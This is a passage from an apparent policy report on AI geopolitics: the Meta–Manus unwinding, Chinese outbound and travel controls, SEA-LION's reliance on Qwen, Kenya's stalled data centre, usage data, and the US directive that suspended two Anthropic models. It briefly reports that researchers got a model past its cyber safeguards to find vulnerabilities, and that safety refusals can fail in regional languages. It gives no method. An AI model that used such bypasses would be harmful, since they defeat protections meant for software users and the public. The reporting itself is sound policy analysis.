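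Meta and Manus took months to separate. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early backers, including Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and that it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete part of the data created under Meta's ownership.

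By October the acquisition was undone. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that Manus's parent had raised more than US$500 million (the headline is in Singapore dollars) in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent taking part. Meta's engineers still knew what they had seen in the months before the separation. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told AFP in an article carried by SpaceWar that this was a secondary issue for China, which aimed to warn entrepreneurs not to transfer sensitive know-how abroad without permission.

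Singapore was Manus's legal home, but it did not object to China's order blocking the deal with Meta or protect the company from it. Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026) reports that government minister Chee Hong Tat said in July that the order had broken no local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States.

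Chambers defends the order as protection for Chinese industry. It argues that start-ups benefit from China's data, engineers and cheap electricity, and should not be free to take the results to an American buyer. It compares the order to the American campaign against TikTok, whose parent, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its main operations in China. The United States also looked beyond where the company was registered. Its claim was clearer, however, because ByteDance had bought an American company and TikTok had about 170 million American users. Congress published its reasons, and TikTok was able to challenge the law in court.

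### Joint ventures and joint research

Joint research can bring the two powers' technology together without anyone buying a company. In 2023 researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built AceGPT, an Arabic language model, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. The *Financial Times* reported that some people at the Saudi university feared it could lose access to American chips because of its Chinese ties.

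American export rules generally do not cover published technology or findings, so the researchers needed no permission to use Llama 2. Restricting such work would achieve little, since anyone can read the paper and download the model. Unpublished knowledge is more valuable. People who work together learn which methods failed and how to keep a large training run going, and they may never write this down.

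Joint ventures raise a further problem for rules based on ownership. Suppose an Emirati company owns 60% of a data business and a Chinese company owns 40%. The business would normally count as Emirati because it has an Emirati parent and an office in Abu Dhabi, even though the Chinese partner's engineers could work there every day. A regulator would have to look at staffing and access to systems, which do not appear in a share register.

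### Skilled workers who change countries

The career of Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese chip engineer, shows how expertise can reach China in several steps. Liang left TSMC in 2009 and later joined Samsung in South Korea. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. By then the court's order, which was based on his duties to TSMC as a former employer, had expired.

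American export law sometimes restricts what people can share and whom they can help. Giving controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, have also needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. These rules restrict chipmaking more than AI software, because most knowledge of how to train a language model is not on the control list.

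An analyst at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, described Meta's purchase of Manus to AFP as an "acquihire", a takeover made partly for the staff. Meta gained a team that had already worked together on a successful product, which it could not easily have assembled by hiring people one by one.

### Training data carried to Malaysia

In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre to process it and planned to take the trained model's parameters back to China, according to Asia Times, which cited a *Wall Street Journal* report from that June. The *Journal* also reported that their employer had first rented computing power through a Singaporean subsidiary, then set up a Malaysian company with local directors because the data centre wanted to avoid scrutiny.

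The *Journal* found no apparent breach of the law, although some headlines called this smuggling. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and renting them was legal. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a report from the same week that a Malaysian ministry was checking for a breach. The details come from one newspaper investigation, but the method is well established. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models in the region on a much larger scale.

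A finished model is very hard to stop at a border. At one byte each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive that costs less than a phone. The engineers probably needed suitcases for the training data, but they could have carried the model home in a pocket or sent it over the internet.

The US government briefly had a rule on model parameters. The January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers would also have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training. If the 300 servers held eight H100s each and ran for 90 days at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would have performed:

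2,400 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 7% of the threshold, so the rule, which Washington never enforced, would have missed this model anyway.

### What rules based on headquarters catch and miss

The American chip rules depend on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to the American law firm Crowell & Moring, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that this test was still in force. The test can cover the Malaysian company that the engineers' employer set up, provided the seller discovers who the ultimate parent is. Local directors and an offshore holding company make the parent harder to identify.

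Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a data centre that bought chips to serve such a customer would now need a licence. 300 servers with H100s would have a combined total processing performance of about 38 million, more than three times the threshold. The rule still doesn't control the model that the chips are used to produce.

The test also gives a company a reason to move. As a Singaporean company with a Cayman parent, Manus would apparently have escaped the restriction on Chinese customers. Under Meta it had an American parent. If it moved its headquarters back to China, the restriction would apply, even though its engineers and software might be much the same throughout. Manus shows this weakness of the American test, but also its main advantage, which is that a company can usually tell in advance whether the restriction applies to it.

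China's approach is harder to evade because it depends on where the technology and the team came from. It is also much less predictable, because nobody outside the government knows how many Chinese engineers or how much early work in Beijing would bring a foreign company under review. A joint research project that publishes everything or an engineer who resigns could fall outside both countries' ownership rules.

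### China's controls on investment and travel

China has since written much of this approach into law, through outbound investment regulations that took effect on 1 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) explains that the regulations cover people living in China, such as founders, as well as companies. Officials can treat a series of steps as one arrangement, so a start-up that moves its staff one year and seeks foreign investors the next may have to answer for both.

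Article 13 of the regulations bars companies from getting around China's technology controls by sending engineers abroad or training foreign staff. Data transfers can also require approval, so the hard-drive trip could now cause more legal trouble in China than it did in Malaysia. Research centres abroad that continue work begun in China may come under scrutiny too.

Article 15 creates a security review for outbound investments and for later sales of the assets. Violators face fines of up to 1% of the investment, or $20 million on a $2 billion deal. Officials can also order them to sell their shares, which is a far greater threat to an investor. The Jerusalem Post notes that the regulations do not specify which deals endanger national security, and detailed rules were not yet available when the regulations were published.

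Beijing is also discouraging the foreign funding and offshore structures that make such moves attractive. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* reports that Moonshot and StepFun, another Chinese AI developer, were told to turn down American money. The law firm Withers reports that China's securities regulator is steering companies to list their Chinese companies in Hong Kong directly rather than through offshore parents.

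Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI specialists at Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By late September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

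A public regulation followed on 15 September. It lets officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export or technology rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that a person's job or employer is not sufficient grounds for a ban. The approvals that Bloomberg describes appear to go further, since they apply to people nobody has accused of anything. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes that exit bans on these grounds have no fixed time limit. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, had found no reports of such a ban by 6 November.

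Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China interprets the regulation only from actual cases, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. The restrictions may also drive away some of the people China wants to keep. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. If a founder leaves before building anything in China and starts the company in Singapore, Chinese regulators have much less to claim.

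### Allegations about G42 and China's armed forces

American officials have also worried that technology shared with a civilian company in the Gulf could reach China's armed forces. G42 drew most of the suspicion before it dropped its Chinese suppliers. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that American intelligence agencies feared the company could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government.

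The House committee on China alleged in a January 2024 letter that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology and companies to strengthen its armed forces. G42 denied links to the Chinese government or its military industry.

The public evidence is weak. Shared directors and business partners can show that a company had an opportunity to pass on technology, but not that it did so. When the committee asked the Commerce Department to investigate, it was seeking evidence as much as reporting a finding. Classified intelligence may be stronger, but outsiders cannot assess it. Washington's later decision to let G42 import chips without a licence does not show whether the company had passed on technology earlier, because the decision came after G42 broke with China.

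### Turkish drones and their foreign parts

Turkey's supply of armed drones to Libya is much better documented. In 2019 and 2020 Turkey backed the UN-recognised government in Tripoli in a civil war, while Libya was under a UN arms embargo. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that the weapons on that side included the Kargu-2, a small drone from the Turkish company STM that can use image recognition to find a target and then explodes on it. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

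Many news reports took this to mean that a drone had chosen and killed people by itself. The panel did not document such an attack or confirm any deaths from one, and STM said an operator must select the target. There is strong evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but only weak evidence that it attacked autonomously.

The foreign parts are easier to trace in the Bayraktar TB2, a larger Turkish drone used in the same war. It carried cameras and targeting sensors from the Canadian subsidiary of the American company L3Harris, and an engine from Rotax in Austria. The TB2 can take off, navigate and land automatically, but its crew chooses the targets, so it is AI-enabled only in a limited sense.

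Canada had approved the sensors for Turkey's own use. When TB2s appeared in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in autumn 2020, Canada suspended the exports and opened a review. It cancelled the permits in April 2021 after concluding that Turkey had broken its assurances about how it would use the sensors. The drone's maker, Baykar, turned to the Turkish company Aselsan for a replacement, which left Canada with no control over where drones with the new sensors went.

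## How intermediaries spread one power's AI to others

Third-party countries can spread a leading power's AI by adopting its chips, cloud services or models, adapting them to local needs and passing them on to their region. This process is called onward diffusion. Turkey did much the same with a drone, which it built with foreign sensors and engines and then supplied to other countries. Singapore has done it with language models, some of them based on Chinese ones, which have reached users in neighbouring countries. The UAE has tried to do it with data centres that use American technology, but its best-known project abroad, a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, has stalled.

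The intermediary first chooses a base language model, which another developer has trained at great expense. It trains that model further on local text, then runs the result on its own servers or publishes it for neighbours to use. The adapted model retains the base model's technical formats and some of its behaviour.

### How Singapore adapts foreign models

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of open-weight models from AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme. Singapore has set aside S$70 million (about US$55 million) for SEA-LION and a second national model (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). Tan, a minister, said SEA-LION was not meant to compete with frontier models.

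AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch but switched to foreign base models in 2024. According to Thian's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, it has since used four: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus.

Developers may prefer a base model for its tokenizer, which splits text into the small pieces, or tokens, that the model reads and writes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English may break a Thai or Burmese word into many tokens, which makes answers in those languages slower and more expensive. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi of AI Singapore said that Gemma's tokenizer suited the region's languages better than others did, a comparison Google had an obvious interest in publishing.

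The amount of local training has varied. For the third version, AI Singapore continued the general training of Llama and Gemma on text in 11 languages, then taught the models to follow instructions, according to the research paper *SEA-LION*. The first Qwen version followed in November 2025. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens and that the joint project added 100 billion from Southeast Asian languages:

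100 billion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.3%.

A small amount of additional training can considerably improve a model's Malay or Tamil, but nearly all of this model's general knowledge came from its original training by Alibaba. Alibaba also gave technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the result.

The May 2026 version also depends on Alibaba for its training. It starts from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and is trained to imitate the word-by-word predictions of a Qwen model with 397 billion, a method called distillation, according to AI Singapore's documentation for the model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. AI Singapore chose the instructions and examples, in English and seven regional languages, but the predictions came from the larger Chinese model.

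AI Singapore kept using American models alongside Chinese ones, so TechNode's headline overstates the switch to China. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced that version 4.5 was built on both Qwen 3.6 and Google's Gemma 4.

### How SEA-LION reaches the neighbours

Anyone can download SEA-LION from Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models. The first version built on Qwen could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*. A hospital in Jakarta could therefore use it without renting foreign servers. The licence for the May 2026 version lets companies modify the model and sell products based on it.

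Some neighbours have built their own models on SEA-LION. The Indonesian companies Indosat and GoTo based early versions of their Sahabat-AI models on a SEA-LION version of Gemma, so the technology passed from Google to Singapore and then to Indonesia. AI Singapore also works with partners on what it calls "offspring models" for languages with little digital text. Thian says SEA-LION has helped migrant workers in Thailand resolve legal disputes. More than 200 teams registered for a regional developer competition in 2025, though registrations don't show how many products people now use.

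Sharing a model also spreads the standards and working habits used to build and test it. The May 2026 version keeps Qwen's tokenizer and other technical features. AI Singapore tests it partly with English-language benchmarks that its linguists and native speakers have translated and adapted, and uses an open-weight OpenAI model to judge the model's conversations. A developer in Manila who adopts it gets Chinese engineering, American ways of measuring quality and Singaporean language data.

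AI Singapore also leaves safety work to the developer, warning that the model "has not been aligned for safety". It offers a separate set of filters, SEA-Guard, trained to recognise toxic language and self-harm in Southeast Asian contexts. Such filters are useful because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in a regional language.

### The data centre that Kenya did not get

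Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024 and announced that the two companies would extend its cloud services to the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. During President William Ruto's visit to Washington that May, the companies promised to build a data centre northwest of Nairobi as an early showcase of the plan. It would run on geothermal power and sell cloud services to businesses and the government. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that the data centre was due to open in May 2026, but the project stalled before construction began.

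President Ruto blames a lack of electricity. He said the centre would need 1,000 megawatts, a third of Kenya's installed capacity, and that switching it on would mean cutting off half the country. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports instead that Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year, and that talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as Microsoft asked. Semafor adds that Kenya's treasury never approved the state funding that the project needed.

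The payment dispute explains the delay better. At the planned cost of Stargate UAE, $30 billion for one gigawatt, $1 billion would buy only 33 megawatts. Even if an ordinary cloud data centre cost a third as much per megawatt, $1 billion would buy about 100 megawatts, or 3% of Kenya's capacity. Ruto's figure of 1,000 megawatts must therefore be for a much larger campus than the first $1 billion could have paid for. For comparison, another company, Nxtra, is building a 44-megawatt centre in Kenya. Ruto also had a reason to emphasise electricity, because the government was seeking $38 billion for power plants and other large projects.

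Nobody has formally cancelled the data centre. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's information ministry, called it "not failed or withdrawn", according to PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country*. In September 2026 Microsoft put Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, in charge of East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described the project as Microsoft's most stalled in Africa.

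### The UAE's other projects abroad

G42 has announced projects in several other countries, but they are at an early stage. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports an agreement to install a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras. Developing Telecoms published the announcement of an AI and cloud project with a Vietnamese consortium. In October 2026, G42 and five of its companies signed memoranda of understanding in Greece (Yovchev, 2026, *G42 in Greece*). Such memoranda usually don't commit either side to build anything.

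The Emirati government has also pledged $1 billion for AI in Africa, according to The National's *UAE announces $1bn initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa* (2025). Fast Company Middle East notes that the money should help Emirati companies win work there. Africa has only 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026), so the money could make a difference. But the Kenyan case shows that announcing a sum is not enough. Each new data centre needs electricity and paying customers, and if it uses advanced American chips, it may also need permission from Washington. AI Singapore, by contrast, can give its model to another country at almost no extra cost.

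The UAE passes on Chinese technology too. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* describes how MBZUAI, the country's state-backed AI university, built the open-weight model K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and trained it on Cerebras hardware. G42 had to give up its Chinese shareholdings to get American chips, but MBZUAI, in the same city, could download a Chinese model and publish its own version worldwide.

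### Which countries use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use, which covers 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given quarter:

| Economy or group | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
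| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Most of the first column comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second column combines two news reports about the report's next edition, RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

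The UAE and Singapore lead the world in using AI as well as trying to spread it. Much of the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries comes from internet access, which reaches 90% of people in the Global North and 66% in the Global South. Dividing the first-quarter figures for AI use by those shares suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI, a much smaller gap.

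Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymous data from its own products. In *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the data for differences in device access and for mobile phone use. The estimates are probably least certain where most people go online by phone and few own a Windows computer. The measure also counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who uses AI all day, and it does not record whose model they used.

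Microsoft thinks that better performance in local languages helped AI spread in Asia. South Korea's share of users rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft links an earlier jump there to the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Other causes could have contributed, but the trend is a challenge for projects such as Singapore's SEA-LION, because neighbouring countries will have less need for a Singaporean model if the leading powers' models become fluent in Thai and Malay.

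### How much the world uses Chinese models

American chatbots were far more popular than Chinese ones in the most detailed international comparison. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, used website traffic from 135 countries to compare visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese services. The American services received about 93% of the 8.2 billion visits in August 2025, which leaves about 570 million for the Chinese ones. Visits to Chinese sites had risen by 460% in two months around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, so the market could change quickly.

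OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reported on OpenRouter data from late 2025, so the figure in its headline is a share of usage on OpenRouter only. By June 2026, Chinese models were processing about 18 trillion tokens a week there, more than three times as many as American models.

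These results can both be right. Website visits measure people chatting but miss phone apps and models that run inside other products. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. A single AI agent can also use more tokens than thousands of people chatting. The data are also nearly a year apart, and Chinese models improved in the meantime.

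Neither source covers models that people download and run themselves. Researchers often count downloads instead, but downloads don't measure use. If a software company runs fifty automatic tests a day and each one downloads a fresh copy of Qwen, it will add more than 18,000 downloads in a year, even if it has no customers. A ministry that downloads the model once and makes it available to 100,000 civil servants adds only one. Qwen's own count also leaves out people who download versions of SEA-LION that are built on Qwen.

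*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. American patents hardly mentioned these models, although they often cited Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents. That is plausible, since Airbnb's chief executive has publicly said that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, but missing patent references can't show how common such use is.

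### What kinds of influence follow

First, a model could give its country of origin influence through its content. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Later developers can reduce this influence. The American company Perplexity retrained a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that year to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Retraining was necessary because the censorship was in the model itself, and it removed at least much of that censorship.

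It is unclear whether SEA-LION has inherited censorship from Qwen. The documentation for the May 2026 version lists tests of translation, toxicity and cultural knowledge, among others, but none of political censorship. Questions about the South China Sea would be a useful test, because China's claims there conflict with those of Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia. American models have their own slant, and AI Singapore told Google that existing models reflected the worldviews of "the West Coast and China".

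Technical lock-in, the difficulty of changing suppliers, is much greater for infrastructure than for models. AI Singapore has changed base models several times and can reuse its language data with each new one. A government that had moved its records and software to a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would have found it far harder to switch.

Access to data also depends on where the model runs. If a ministry runs Qwen on its own computers without an outside connection, Alibaba receives none of the ministry's questions. DeepSeek's own chatbot, by contrast, sends conversations to servers in China. American cloud companies raise a similar concern. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that the US Cloud Act can apply to data on American-owned servers abroad. The act could have applied to the data centre in Kenya even with an Emirati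 partner. These examples show that governments may be able to obtain data, but they don't show how often governments do so.

The evidence for diplomatic credit is the weakest. Governments clearly expect some, and the Kenyan project symbolized closer relations with Washington, which wanted to counter Chinese influence in East Africa. But an announcement shows only what a government hopes to gain. The stalled project may even have reduced goodwill toward the United States. An intermediary can also get much of the credit, since a Thai worker who gets legal help from SEA-LION may never have heard of Alibaba.

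### Whether open weights give their maker leverage

Open-weight models may spread widely without giving their makers much power, because nobody can take back a published copy. Alibaba's original licence for Qwen also lets AI Singapore modify the model and publish the result. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. On this view, China has given away something valuable, and the countries that adopt it become more independent.

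Others argue that the influence comes later, as developers build tools around a model and begin to rely on its next release. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) treats open models as a source of soft power and calls for more American support for them. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance.

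Google published the core of Android, its phone software, and manufacturers around the world adopted it. When the United States restricted business with Huawei in 2019, Huawei could still use the open code, but its new phones lost Google's app store and services. Google's leverage came from the services and updates it supplied alongside the code. Alibaba would gain similar leverage if developers came to depend on its cloud services, or on new models that it could stop publishing.

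SEA-LION gives some support to both views. AI Singapore returned to Alibaba for a newer base model within six months, and this time it also used a second Qwen model as the teacher. An older copy would have kept working but fallen further behind competitors each month. AI Singapore also released a version based on Google's Gemma, so Alibaba could not have stopped the project by withholding Qwen.

Alibaba's leverage over AI Singapore is small as long as other companies publish models of similar quality. If Google and other American developers stopped doing so, AI Singapore would have far fewer alternatives, and a decision by Alibaba to keep its next Qwen model closed could delay new models in several Southeast Asian countries.

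## How access to chips, cloud services and models can be withdrawn

Alibaba can keep its next Qwen model closed, but it cannot take back the copy that AI Singapore has already downloaded. People who use an American model over the internet have no copy of their own. In June 2026, they lost access to two of the most capable American models within hours after the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic.

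### What a supplier state can stop at each layer

| What a country uses | What the supplier state can stop | When users would notice | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns and runs | Replacements, repairs and software updates | After months or years | The machines already installed |
| New chips | Deliveries | At the next planned expansion | Everything already installed |
| A cloud service run by a foreign company | The whole service, even from a local building | Within hours or days | Data and software copied elsewhere |
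| A closed model reached over a network | All use of the model | Within hours | Other models |
| Open weights it has downloaded | Later versions, and copies on foreign websites | At the next release | The downloaded copy, on machines the country controls |

Installed chips are the hardest to withdraw. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, so Washington would have to act through the company that runs them. But chips do break down. Meta reported in 2024 that while it was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, Meta would have to replace about 9% of these chips a year if every fault ruined one. The true figure is lower because a restart fixes many faults. A country without spare parts would therefore lose its capacity gradually.

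A halt in chip deliveries would do more harm by making the country fall behind as others add computing power. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count, so a country whose stock stayed the same would have lost more than 60% of its share of the total.

Cloud services can be cut off much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara days earlier. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A customer may therefore have to consider the laws of governments other than its supplier's own.

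### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities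 in the company's tests.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person in any country could use either of two Anthropic models, and the rule covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models stayed available.

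The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets officials set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets them require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knows of no earlier case in which the US government used these grounds to restrict every foreigner.

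*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the legal argument depends on what the government was controlling. Export law fits a model's weights best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees, not its ordinary customers. Dangerous answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technical information. A ban on all foreign use is the most legally doubtful, because export rules had not traditionally covered foreigners' access to software running in the United States. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to cover such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June letter.

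### How allied governments reacted

Two days after the letter, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said Europe could not settle for being a market for technology controlled elsewhere. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects similar statements from European politicians outside government. One of them, Jordan Bardella, president of France's National Rally party, wanted France to speed up its support for the French AI developer Mistral.

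The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies met in France from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and asked for access to the best models. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use advanced American models.

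The first exemptions went to American organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, and it also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about failed safeguards, and computing power for testing and research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 had to wait longer because Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for international partners, according to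 Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The immediate damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and most could fall back on an older model, though Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

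*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The order's terms support that view. It applied to every foreign country, covered only the two newest models of one company, and ended up cutting off Americans too. Allies still have reason to worry, because they received no warning and Washington had published no criteria for such orders. *Anthropic clash with U.S. government shows its failure to play by Trump* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, on the day of the first exemptions. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July.

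### Which governments have legal reach over a data centre

A data centre abroad can come within American legal reach if an American company runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common this is, using public information on 775 finished or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. The paper assigned legal reach over each project to the country where its operator has its headquarters. It defined the operator as the company that runs the site or sells cloud services from it, which excluded companies that only supplied money or hardware.

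| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues then added the data centres inside the United States, using an estimate that these have 54% of the world's capacity. They treated investment as a measure of computing power:

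0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

By this method, roughly 76% of the world's compute is within American legal reach. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by the biggest technology companies, and may not hold for other sites. Chinese projects are under-reported, which could make the 76% too high, but if American companies ran all the projects with unknown operators, the share would rise to 93%.

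Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. American cloud companies run other data centres in several of these countries, and some of the projects may have American operators that had not been announced. Every AI project whose processors the researchers could identify used American designs, so Washington could restrict replacements and expansion even without an American operator.

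The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the UAE campus and most of Humain's projects. Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, places 72% of AI compute in the United States and 18% outside both leading powers. If American companies run 56% of that 18%, as in the study's AI projects, the calculation becomes:

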